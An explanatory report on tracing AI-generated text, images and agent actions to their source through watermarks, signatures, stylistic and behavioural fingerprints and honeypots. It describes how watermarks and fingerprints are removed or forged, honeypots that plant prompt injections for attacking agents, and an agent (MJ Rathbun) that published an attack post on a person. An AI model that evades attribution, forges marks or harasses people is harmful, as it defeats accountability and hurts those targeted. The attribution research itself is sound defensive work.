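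A watermark that identifies the account would be very useful when a provider has already deleted its request logs, because investigators could trace the account from the text itself. But it needs a lot of text. Distinguishing 100 million accounts takes 27 bits, so a 200-token passage has only about seven tokens for each bit, and one wrong bit could identify someone else's account. Even a correct account number may lead only to a reseller or a stolen account. A watermark that identifies only the model version would need just a few bits.

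Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check this, because a system with one shared key looks the same to them as a system with a key for each customer. Only an audit of the company's keys could settle the question. There is no evidence that Anthropic's statement is false, but an investigator should ask a developer whether its marks distinguish accounts or versions.

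### Removal is a nuisance, forgery is worse

How easily a watermark can be removed depends on its strength and the length of the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text from a strict version of their watermark, which never uses tokens on a "red list". Even an editor who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens could create at most 400 red ones, which would leave the detection score z at about 6.3 with γ = 0.5. Deployed watermarks are weaker and seem to be more fragile. Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's watermark falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

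According to Nemecek and colleagues, rewording by a second model substantially weakens marks of this kind, and translation removes them. They also cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. A GitHub tool intended to remove Claude's mark collected more than ten thousand stars within a week of Anthropic's announcement, but nobody had published evidence that it worked.

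An attacker who removes a watermark deprives investigators of a lead, but one who forges a watermark directs them to an innocent developer, or to an innocent customer if the mark encodes an account. The risk of forgery matters most when a prosecutor or plaintiff offers the watermark as proof of guilt.

Researchers have measured how hard a watermark is to forge by the number of marked texts an attacker needs to collect. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), a new attack needed 2,000 texts to do as well as an earlier one did with 10,000. *StealthInk* (2025), which proposes a multi-bit watermark, tested several designs against an attacker who had collected responses to 30,000 prompts. An ordinary customer could probably collect a few thousand responses without attracting much attention. But the attacker in *StealthInk* targeted Llama 2, an open-weight model, and the number of texts needed to forge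 a commercial watermark may be quite different.

A watermark can wrongly implicate a model even if no one imitates the mark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes attacks that change a few words of a watermarked text, making harmless writing harmful without removing the mark. *DITTO* (2025) builds on the finding that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit the mark, so a company that trained a model on Claude's answers might accidentally produce text that seems to come from Claude.

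A watermark can mislead investigators even when no one is trying to deceive them. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry its watermark, because Claude chooses every word. If a person writes a threat in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, a detector may correctly find the watermark even though a human composed the threat.

The very small probabilities in the z-test do not account for any of this. They measure how often unmarked text would match by chance, just as the rarity of Olympic Destroyer's copied Rich header measured only how unlikely an accidental match was. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody forged the mark in a particular case, forgery is still about 30 million times more likely than an accidental match, which has a chance of 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A court can therefore learn almost nothing from the smaller figure about forgery, which is the main risk.

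### A secret key and a test that others can repeat

A defendant would normally want an independent expert to repeat the test. With most watermarks, the expert needs the same key the developer uses to make the marks. Publishing the key would let anyone check a text, but it would also let them forge marks or find out exactly which words to change to remove one. If the developer keeps the key secret, everyone else has to trust the developer's detector.

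Someone disputing an accusation based on a watermark is in a poor position. Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic will calibrate its own detector, decide who may use it and handle disputes over its results. Anthropic may also have its own interest in the outcome of a dispute over whether Claude was involved. Existing public interfaces for watermark detection give a verdict instead of the score, so an expert can't tell a borderline result from an overwhelming one.

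Some designs reduce this problem by using separate keys for making and checking a mark, so anyone can test for the mark without being able to forge it. A court could also give an independent expert access under seal to the key and the detector's scores on known human writing. If the developer had deposited a hash of its key with an outsider beforehand, the expert could confirm that nobody had picked the key afterwards to fit the text.

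In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, Byrne (2026) reports that Aaronson, formerly of OpenAI, was pleased that the EU's marking law had passed but disappointed that the public still had no effective detection tools. But if a detector were public, an attacker could keep editing a text until the detector stopped finding the mark.

### Following a signature from key to verification

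Digital signatures solve the problem of the shared key because the signer makes signatures with a private key, and the public key can only check them. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses these signatures to attach a record of origin, called a Content Credential, to an image or other file.

Suppose someone posts a fake photograph of a burning oil refinery and the owner's share price falls. The picture came from a commercial image generator. Its credential would work like this:

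1. The image company creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, checks who the company is and signs a certificate linking its name to the public key.
3. When the generator makes the picture, the company's software computes a hash of the image data. It puts the hash in a manifest, a short record of the tool and what it did, and signs the manifest with the private key.
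4. The software stores the manifest, signature and certificate in the image file.
5. An investigator's software recomputes the hash from the picture. If anyone has changed a pixel, the hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.
6. The software then uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and that the authority has not withdrawn it.

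The company computes a signature $s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m)$, where $m$ is the manifest, and anyone can check it by running $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, s)$. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid $s$ without the private key, so a signature, unlike a watermark, carries no realistic risk of an accidental match.

If every check passes, the investigator knows that someone used the company's private key to sign a manifest for that exact picture. This is strong evidence that the company's system handled the file. It doesn't show who typed the prompt, or even that the system created the picture. Anthropic attaches credentials even to files that Claude has only processed, so a genuine photograph can get them when somebody asks Claude to convert it to another format.

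The most common failure is probably that the signed record is missing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can destroy it. OpenAI therefore also adds a SynthID watermark to its images. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but carries less information. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither the record nor the watermark, it gives no definite answer about whether OpenAI's systems made the image.

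A signature can also be valid when the attribution is wrong. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything in the company's name, and a certificate authority that fails to check properly may issue a certificate to an impostor. A signing program may also accept an image made elsewhere and record it as its own output.

If someone steals a company's signing key in March and the company notices in June, every signature from those months is doubtful. A trusted timestamp from February would show that a signature predates the theft. Without one, the thief could write an earlier date in the manifest, and the investigator would need the company's generation logs to check whether it had made the picture.

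### Signed requests and identifiers for agents

A company can sign an agent's web requests in much the same way. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, lets a program sign selected parts of a request, such as the address it wants and the time. The website looks up the sender's public key and checks the signature. A short expiry time makes it harder to copy an old request and resend it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web from the company's servers, began signing its requests this way in 2025.

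If a website's log contains a valid signature from OpenAI, the site's owner knows which company to ask and has a value that the company can look up in its records, but doesn't know who gave the agent its instructions. To repeat the check later, the site needs to store the signature and the signed parts of the request, because an ordinary log contains only an address and a time.

Signatures like this help much less with an agent such as MJ Rathbun, because the operator's harness made the web requests and the provider had nothing to sign. An operator could sign with their own key, but somebody planning an attack is unlikely to register one. Investigators therefore can't tell from a missing signature whether a model was involved.

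*Visibility into AI Agents*, the 2024 proposal for activity logs, also suggests giving agents identifiers that other people can see. An identifier could record the model, the deployer and the particular instance of the agent. But anyone can copy an unsigned identifier. A signed one is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it, and it can become wrong if the operator switches models and the issuer doesn't update it.

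### Who marks output in late 2026

Most of the recent growth in marking comes from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of generative systems to ensure their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in The Next Web, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*). The duty covers text, images, audio and video, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

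About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the law. The code accepts watermarking as one suitable technique and commits signatories to provide detection. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the code doesn't specify a shared detector, independent audits or a common way of measuring errors. The law is meant to show that content is artificial, which a mark can do without identifying a model version or an operator.

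Text marking among the three largest American developers differs a good deal:

| Developer | Which text carries a watermark | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | The public had no tool for the deployed mark in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Output from supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners | Eligible groups such as regulators, police, media and independent researchers |
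| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, with a rollout that began in October 2026; elsewhere only if an API customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic first promised text marks for new models and has since added them to many older ones. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists marked models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings. An investigator who finds no mark needs to know when the text was generated, by which model and with what settings before drawing any conclusion, but often has none of this information.

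A developer's own software, or an attacker's harness, usually reaches a model through the API. Rijo reports that OpenAI leaves the watermark off in the API unless the customer enables it, and an attacker has no reason to do so. OpenAI may have good reason to be cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Still, this choice leaves a large gap in the evidence available to anyone investigating an agent.

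The post attacking Scott Shambaugh was about 1,100 words of prose, a good length for detecting a watermark. When MJ Rathbun published it in February 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had deployed a text watermark. If an agent used Claude to publish a similar post today, a detector might well find the watermark. Shambaugh probably wouldn't qualify to run the detector himself, and might have to persuade a journalist or the police to do it. If the agent used OpenAI's API with the default setting, the post would have no watermark.

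California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start date from January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers images, audio and video but not text. It requires a hidden disclosure containing, as far as technically feasible, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. These details make it more useful for attribution than the EU's general duty. Providers must also offer the public a free detection tool.

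None of these rules gives investigators a dependable mark on text from an open-weight model. SynthID-Text, textGrain and the green-list method all work in the software that draws each token, and anyone running the model on their own machine can use software without them. Some watermarks are part of the weights instead, such as GaussMark, which Dao and colleagues tested. It adds a small random pattern to the model's parameters, which makes it harder to switch off. But the developer has to add it before release, and copies of earlier unmarked models will stay in circulation. For text from those copies, investigators have to rely on fingerprints, which need no cooperation from the developer.

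## Identifying a model from the text and code it produced

An investigator who has a threatening email but no log, watermark or signature can still examine the text. Language models have habits of vocabulary, layout and content that can act as a fingerprint, a pattern that helps tell one model from another but that nobody added for that purpose. How much to trust a fingerprint test depends mostly on how closely the case resembles the experiments that support the test.

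### Why models write differently

Models write differently because they rarely give the next token the same probabilities. These probabilities differ because developers choose different training data and then reward different kinds of answer. Chance differences in training also affect how a model writes. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments such as *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), in which researchers could tell apart models that differed only in details such as their random starting values or the order of their training data.

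The usual way to find these differences is to train a classifier. Researchers give the same prompts to every candidate model, collect thousands of answers and label each with the model that produced it. Training adjusts the classifier until it predicts the labels well, and the researchers then test it on answers that were not used in training.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell apart answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 answers from each model for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They then altered the text in several ways and trained a new classifier each time to find out how the models' answers differed.

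| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with placeholders for the words | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Much of what distinguishes the models is vocabulary, since accuracy stays near 89% even with the words in random order. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "based on" and "according to". But some differences remained after translation, so they must be partly differences in content.

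The paraphrasing figure is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from a classifier trained on paraphrased examples. To build such a classifier, an investigator would need to know that someone had reworded the text, and roughly how.

### Questioning a system that still answers

If the suspect system is still running, an investigator can send it prompts chosen to bring out differences between models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) started with about 50 such prompts and kept the eight that worked best together. The pool included questions about who made the model, requests it should refuse, ethical questions with a conventional answer, and sentences that mix languages. Refusals are useful because their wording differs between models and changes little when a deployer gives the model a new persona.

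Asking a model for its name is unreliable by itself. SOLAR-10.7B said it was GPT-3, and Qwen2-7B said it came from DeepMind. Pasquini and colleagues think this usually happens because a model's training data included other models' output.

In tests on 42 model versions, with system prompts and settings that were not used in training, LLMmap's classifier was 95.3% accurate with eight probes and about 90% accurate with three. An open-set version converts the answers into a list of numbers and finds the nearest entry in a database, so users can add a new model without retraining. It was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% of the time for models added to the database only afterwards. A further step, which decides whether the model is missing from the database, was right about 82% of the time.

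An operator who expects such probes can disguise the model's answers. Pasquini and colleagues more than halved LLMmap's accuracy by replacing the replies to two kinds of probe, then recovered most of it by using other kinds. *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) identified nine open-weight models with 94% accuracy using only three probes. But when a second model reworded every answer, LLMmap's accuracy on those models fell from at least 90% to between 5% and 45%.

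A live test also can identify only the model in use that day. MJ Rathbun's operator said they switched between several models, so even a correct identification in March would have been weak evidence of which model wrote a post in February.

### Newer models, unfamiliar subjects and reworded text

The models in Sun and colleagues' study are now about two years old, so a classifier trained on them today would have to identify text from their successors. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training classifiers on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and testing them on the three later ones. They also tested them on patents and technical questions, which were not in the training data, with a new system prompt. For each model family, their own method, ATLAS, trains a small add-on to an open-weight model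 so that it predicts that family's writing. It then checks which add-on best predicts the disputed text.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New subjects | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New subjects and new versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The test in the last row is the closest to a real incident, and the better method gets it wrong about a quarter of the time. Even this test is easier than the task most investigators face, because the method only has to identify the model's family and every text came from one of the five families.

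Modarres and colleagues tested how well fingerprints survive rewording. They collected about 800 answers from each of eight models and combined features of layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning. Accuracy was 81.4% on the original answers and 71.9% after a model had paraphrased them in full. When they also cropped the beginnings and endings and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy fell to 55.9%. The method still did much better than guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time, but it misidentified the model almost half the time. With only 50 words of text altered in all these ways, accuracy was between 22% and 27%.

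The classifier's success depended as much on the task as on the disguise. When Modarres and colleagues trained it on other sets of prompts and tested it on a new one, it reached 95% on arguments and advice but only 36% on rewriting somebody else's text. A prompt that supplies most of the content leaves the model few choices. By this measure, the post attacking Scott Shambaugh would have been a fairly good candidate for a fingerprint test, because it was a long argument that the agent appears to have written itself, while a phishing email adapted from a template would be a poor one.

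Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that deliberate rewriting can make classifiers attribute text to a chosen innocent model about 61% of the time. A match is therefore weaker evidence when somebody had a reason to frame that model's developer. Modarres and colleagues warn against using their own method as the sole basis for a decision about a person.

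### Fingerprints in code

Models also differ in how they write code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) introduced a dataset of 32,000 C programs written by eight models. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites 94.5% accuracy in distinguishing C code from five leading models, and warns that these differences can change quickly when developers release new models. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found consistent differences between four models in each of four programming languages.

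*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether current commercial models could tell if they had written a piece of code. The models' balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is guessing. When they had to pick their own program from a pair, their success depended mostly on whether it was the longer one. A chatbot's answer about who wrote a piece of malware is therefore close to worthless as evidence.

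Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out comments, type hints and the names of local variables. This left most of the models' results at chance, but a trained classifier could still separate most pairs. All of this work uses complete programs from a known list of models, but incident responders often have only a few short commands, or a script that a person has edited and partly copied from the internet.

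### Relatives that look alike

Many models are trained on other models' output, a practice known as distillation, and come to write like them. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier had distinguished the two families with 96.5% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 59.8% on the retrained pair. They also trained two copies of Qwen, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and could distinguish the copies 98.9% of the time. The training text affected the output more than the base model did.

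Ko and colleagues used this inheritance to identify the teachers of distilled models. With GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates, ATLAS picked the right teacher for all six distilled models they checked. They then ran it on models whose developers had reported no teacher. It attributed 94% of MiniMax-M2.7's texts, and about 85% of Kimi-K2.6's and GLM 5.2's, to Claude, and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. Ko and colleagues do not treat this as proof of distillation, and ATLAS had to choose one of the three families even if none of them was the teacher.

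The cause hardly matters to an investigator, because a test that includes Claude but not Kimi among its candidates will probably attribute Kimi's writing to Claude, and do so consistently enough to look convincing. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their candidates, their classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. Testing more text from the same agent would not help, because the test would repeat the same mistake.

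Adding the related models to the list does help. When the classifier had examples of both, Modarres and colleagues could tell three distilled models from their teachers 75% to 99.6% of the time. Different Llama models were harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 61% to 72% for each pair, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on mathematics, varying the strength of the change in small steps. The strongest version was fairly easy to tell from the original, but neighbouring versions were nearly indistinguishable. A fingerprint may therefore be fairly good evidence that the output came from a Llama model, but hardly any evidence of which fine-tune produced it.

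### The argument that some sources cannot be identified

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that in realistic settings no amount of output can single out the model behind it. They treat a model as the set of all texts it could produce. An investigator sees texts from that set one after another, and succeeds if, from some point on, they name the right model and never change their answer. Whether this is possible depends on the candidates:

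- If the list of candidates is unlimited, the investigator can fail. Whatever texts have appeared so far, somebody might have fine-tuned a model to produce exactly those and no others, so both that model and a general-purpose one would fit.
- If the list is finite and the models can produce different sets of texts, enough examples will eventually rule out the wrong answers.
- If the models can all produce the same texts and differ only in how often they do, the investigator can fail even with a list of two.

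The last case most resembles real language models, since a user can get most of them to write almost anything. The proof uses two toy models that write only strings of x's. Both can write a string of any length, but model 1 writes an even number of x's half the time and model 2 does so only one time in six. An adversary chooses the order in which the investigator sees the strings. If the adversary shows one string of each length, from shortest to longest, the sequence is identical for both models and no method can tell them apart.

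The conclusion depends on that adversary. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that with random samples from the model, the difference in frequencies would show over time. In their example, it shows quickly. A string of even length is 3 times as probable under model 1 as under model 2, and a string of odd length is 0.6 times as probable. Fifty random strings from model 1 would typically include about 25 of each. A sample with that split would be 3²⁵ × 0.6²⁵, or about 2.4 million, times as probable under model 1 as under model 2. This would be very strong evidence that model 1 wrote the sample, but not proof, because model 2 could also have written it.

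Real incidents probably lie between these extremes. An operator can discard typical drafts and send an unusual one, or tell one model to imitate another, and the text is then no longer a random sample. The theorem is a good reason to distrust claims of certainty when the operator was careful, but an investigator can still reach a well-supported probability when the operator was careless.

Cebrian and colleagues also point to the number of candidate models. They estimate that there were more than 30,000 possible models by 2025, doubling about every six months, if each open model can have one fine-tune for each public dataset. Most of these are models that somebody could make but that may not exist. They also call it infeasible to compare text against every model, but their figure of 200 years is for all the text that Americans generate with AI in a year. By their own optimistic estimate, scoring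 one text of 100,000 tokens against every known model would take about 1.3 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer. For a single incident, getting the models' weights is a much bigger obstacle than the computing.

### Comparing two named suspects

Sometimes other evidence has already narrowed the candidates to two models, A and B. An investigator who has the prompt and both models' weights doesn't need a classifier. They can run the disputed text through each model and record the probability it assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If A assigns a token a probability of 30% and B assigns it 20%, that token is 1.5 times as probable under A.

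Multiplying these ratios over the whole text gives the likelihood ratio between the two models. It is easier to add logarithms:

$$\log LR = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log p_A(w_i) - \log p_B(w_i)\right]$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities the two models assign to it. Suppose a text has 400 tokens and $\ln p_A$ exceeds $\ln p_B$ by an average of 0.05, so a typical token is about 5% more probable under A. The sum is 400 × 0.05 = 20, so the text is e²⁰, or roughly 500 million, times more probable if A wrote it than if B did.

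A tiny advantage per token has become an enormous ratio, and a tiny error per token can do the same. Three problems are likely in practice:

- **The prompt is unknown.** The probabilities depend on the deployer's instructions, the agent's memory files and whatever it had just read. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the victim never sees it. If a wrong guess about this material lowers A's average by 0.06, the advantage of 0.05 becomes a deficit of 0.01. The sum is then −4, and the result favours B by about 55 to 1.
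- **Somebody edited the text.** Suppose a person replaced four words, and each replacement is 400 times less probable under A than under B. That subtracts about 24 from the sum and again reverses the result. Ko and colleagues limit how much any one token can contribute for this reason, which improved their accuracy by about five percentage points when versions and subjects were both new.
- **A third model wrote it.** The ratio compares A only with B. If the author was a fine-tune of A that nobody tested, A may well beat B by a factor of 500 million and still be the wrong answer.

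The temperature also matters because it changes the probabilities the software actually used. An investigator can get a more reliable figure by running the same comparison on texts of known origin, with guessed prompts and realistic edits, and counting how often it produces a ratio this large for the wrong model.

Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as Claude and GPT. *kNNProxy* (2026) instead builds a stand-in for each model from samples of its writing, and was right 84% of the time on four older models. The developer could run the comparison with the actual weights. This might be useful if it has deleted the request logs, but it would then usually have lost the prompt too.

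### Checking what an interface really serves

Evidence of a model's name often comes from a settings file or an invoice. If an operator bought access to "Claude" from a reseller, those documents show which model the operator ordered, but the reseller may have served a cheaper one. Investigators may therefore need to test the reseller's interface.

Model equality testing compares a batch of the interface's answers with a batch from a trusted copy of the claimed model. The investigator measures how different the two batches are, then shuffles the answers between them many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes taking one answer per prompt from the interface and ranking it among many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

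These tests work well when one model has been completely replaced by another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, using 250 requests per test, and clearly distinguished substitutes from the models they were presented as. In the hardest case, where hy3 was presented as GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005, meaning that an interface serving the real GLM-5.3 would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 200.

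Partial swaps are harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that model equality testing was no better than chance when the provider substituted another model in only 20% of requests. The test also usually missed small models that the provider had compressed to save memory. It can give false positives too, because different software running identical weights can produce noticeably different answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to prevent this by calibrating its test across a range of legitimate settings. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a dishonest provider can also tune a weaker model to pass common identity checks.

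As with LLMmap, a pass today is only indirect evidence about what the interface served on the day of an attack.

### Tracing one set of weights to another

Police who seize a server may find the model itself. If the file is an unmodified copy of a published model, its hash will match that model's published hash, which identifies it. A fine-tuned model has a different hash, so investigators need to test whether it was derived from a known model.

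General fingerprints aren't very good at identifying which model another was derived from. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to rank the possible parents of 22 derived models, and the true parent came first for only five and in the top three for 11. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a more specialised test, which finds prompts that make the original model more likely to choose one word than another, then checks whether they have the same effect on the suspect model. Nearly all derived models remained detectable when their owners knew only the general idea of the test, but owners who knew the exact prompts and words could evade it completely. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a determined adversary could defeat most existing methods of this kind with little loss in the model's quality. Failing to find a parent is therefore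 only weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

A positive result identifies the developer of the original model but not whoever fine-tuned it, and the fine-tuning may have caused the harmful behavior.

### PromptLock and a model's name inside the code

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The samples came from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files to be checked. The program contained fixed prompts and sent them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama, a tool for running such models on one's own machines. It used the model to write short scripts that would search a victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. ESET had seen no attacks using the program and thought it was probably a proof of concept.

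In early September, researchers at New York University recognised PromptLock as a prototype from their study, Ransomware 3.0. They had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal while testing it.

The embedded prompts were good evidence of what the program was for, and the model's name was good evidence of which model it would request. Neither showed that the program had ever run against a victim. The name also did not prove which model would respond, because anyone running Ollama can give a model any name. The prompts did not show who had written the rest of the program, or whether that author had used AI.

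Nothing in the code identified the operator. Either a criminal or a university laboratory could have written the prompts, and OpenAI would have had no logs of requests to a private copy of gpt-oss-20b. A Bitcoin address in the prompts did suggest a test, because it is widely associated with the currency's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, and a criminal would be unlikely to use it to collect a ransom.

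If a criminal used a program like this, its design would help investigators identify the model. The code contains the prompts and the name of the model, gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are public. An investigator who recovered the generated scripts from a victim's machine could therefore compare their probability under gpt-oss-20b and under other open-weight models. However, short scripts written to precise instructions leave a model few choices, so the investigator might need scripts from many machines to tell which model wrote them.

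## Identifying the model behind an agent from its actions

PromptLock's samples contained whole prompts and the name of a model. An agent that breaks into a company may leave neither. The company's logs show web requests, login attempts and, if the agent got far enough, the commands it ran on the company's machines. The model's reasoning and its messages to the operator stay in the harness, on the attacker's side. Unit 42 could name DeepSeek's model and Hermes Agent because the hacker had accidentally exposed that side. A victim also usually can't use tools such as LLMmap, because they need to query the model.

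Researchers have tried three ways around this:

- **Passive observation** means recording what an agent does anyway, such as its clicks or commands, and comparing the record with those of known models.
- **A decoy service**, or honeypot, is a fake target. The defender designs it so that an agent must supply revealing information to reach the credentials or data on offer.
- **Direct testing** means giving the agent a task that the investigator has chosen and watching how it carries it out.

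Only passive observation works on an ordinary log after the event. A decoy has to be in place before the attack, and it records only attacks on itself, so investigators need other evidence, such as a shared server or a stolen credential, to connect that agent with the one that harmed a real victim. Direct testing requires access to the suspect agent, which a victim rarely has.

### Commands, clicks and timing

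A company in Hugging Face's position would have the agent's commands. Trace, a 2026 method by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, identifies models from the shell commands that agents run on a decoy server. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) report in *Say Shibboleth* that Trace named the right model family in 98% of sessions, with seven models to choose from. The conditions were favourable because every session came from one scenario resembling a capture-the-flag hacking contest, the training and test sessions were run under the same conditions, and each family had only one model. The result is therefore no evidence that Trace can tell two versions of Claude apart, or recognise a model when the operator gives it a different job.

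Website owners can record an agent's clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, with the time of each. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) did this with a small program in each page while 14 models answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. They then used a classifier to identify the model from 41 measurements, such as the average pause between actions and how widely the clicks were spread across the screen.

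The classifier's F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of sessions labelled "Claude" that were Claude's. Recall, $R$, is the share of Claude's sessions that the classifier labelled "Claude".

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose there are 120 Claude sessions, and the classifier labels 100 sessions as Claude's, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 80%, recall is 67% and F1 is 73%. A classifier can't get a high F1 by labelling everything "Claude", because its precision would fall sharply.

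The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia tasks. The average across all 14 models ranged from 73% to 79%, depending on the task. That is still far better than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time.

Timing contributed most to these results. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, the scores dropped sharply, but they largely recovered after the classifier was retrained on delayed sessions. When the researchers gave every agent the same written browsing procedure, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. Retraining helps only if the investigator knows how the operator changed the agent's behaviour. Investigators seldom know the operator's instructions, so the scores before retraining are probably the better guide when an operator has interfered.

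The classifier also needs a fairly long session. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Whoever uses it must control the page, and Scott Shambaugh did not have that control on GitHub. An agent that uses a website through its programming interface leaves no clicks to record.

### How much of the fingerprint belongs to the harness

The harness determines which actions a model can take and what it sees before choosing one. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how much this matters by running six models in two browser harnesses. MidScene.js gives the model only screenshots, while Browser Use also gives it the text of the page's code.

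| Training sessions | Test sessions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | The same harness | 0.80–0.83 |
| One harness | The other harness | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74–0.81 |

A classifier trained on one harness did about as well on the other as guessing among the six models, which would score about 0.17. Training on both harnesses recovered most of the lost performance, so an investigator who doesn't know the harness needs examples from every likely one. Changing the website hurt performance nearly as much. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

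Another experiment shows that the harness can produce a strong signal of its own. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used behaviour and details of the network connection to tell six web agents, human visitors and ordinary web crawlers apart with 100% accuracy on a site they ran themselves. Three of the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences among those three must have come from their harnesses. The result therefore shows that the method can identify an agent product, not the model behind it.

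Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether their classifier could recognise that a session came from a model it hadn't been trained on, leaving out one model at a time. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random session from the unknown model is rated less familiar than one from a known model. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.60, which can still mean getting up to 40% of such pairs wrong. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out it scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four tasks. On those tasks, its sessions tended to look more familiar than those of models the classifier had been trained on, so the classifier would often have attributed them to another model.

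### Decoys that require an answer

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes early decoy servers that hid instructions to AI agents in their login banners and command output, a technique known as prompt injection. Reworr and Volkov assumed that ordinary attack software would ignore the instructions and that a person would respond more slowly than an AI agent, which typically replied within 1.7 seconds. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents. One attacker followed the instructions but was so slow between commands that Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. This method can detect an agent, but it does not identify the model.

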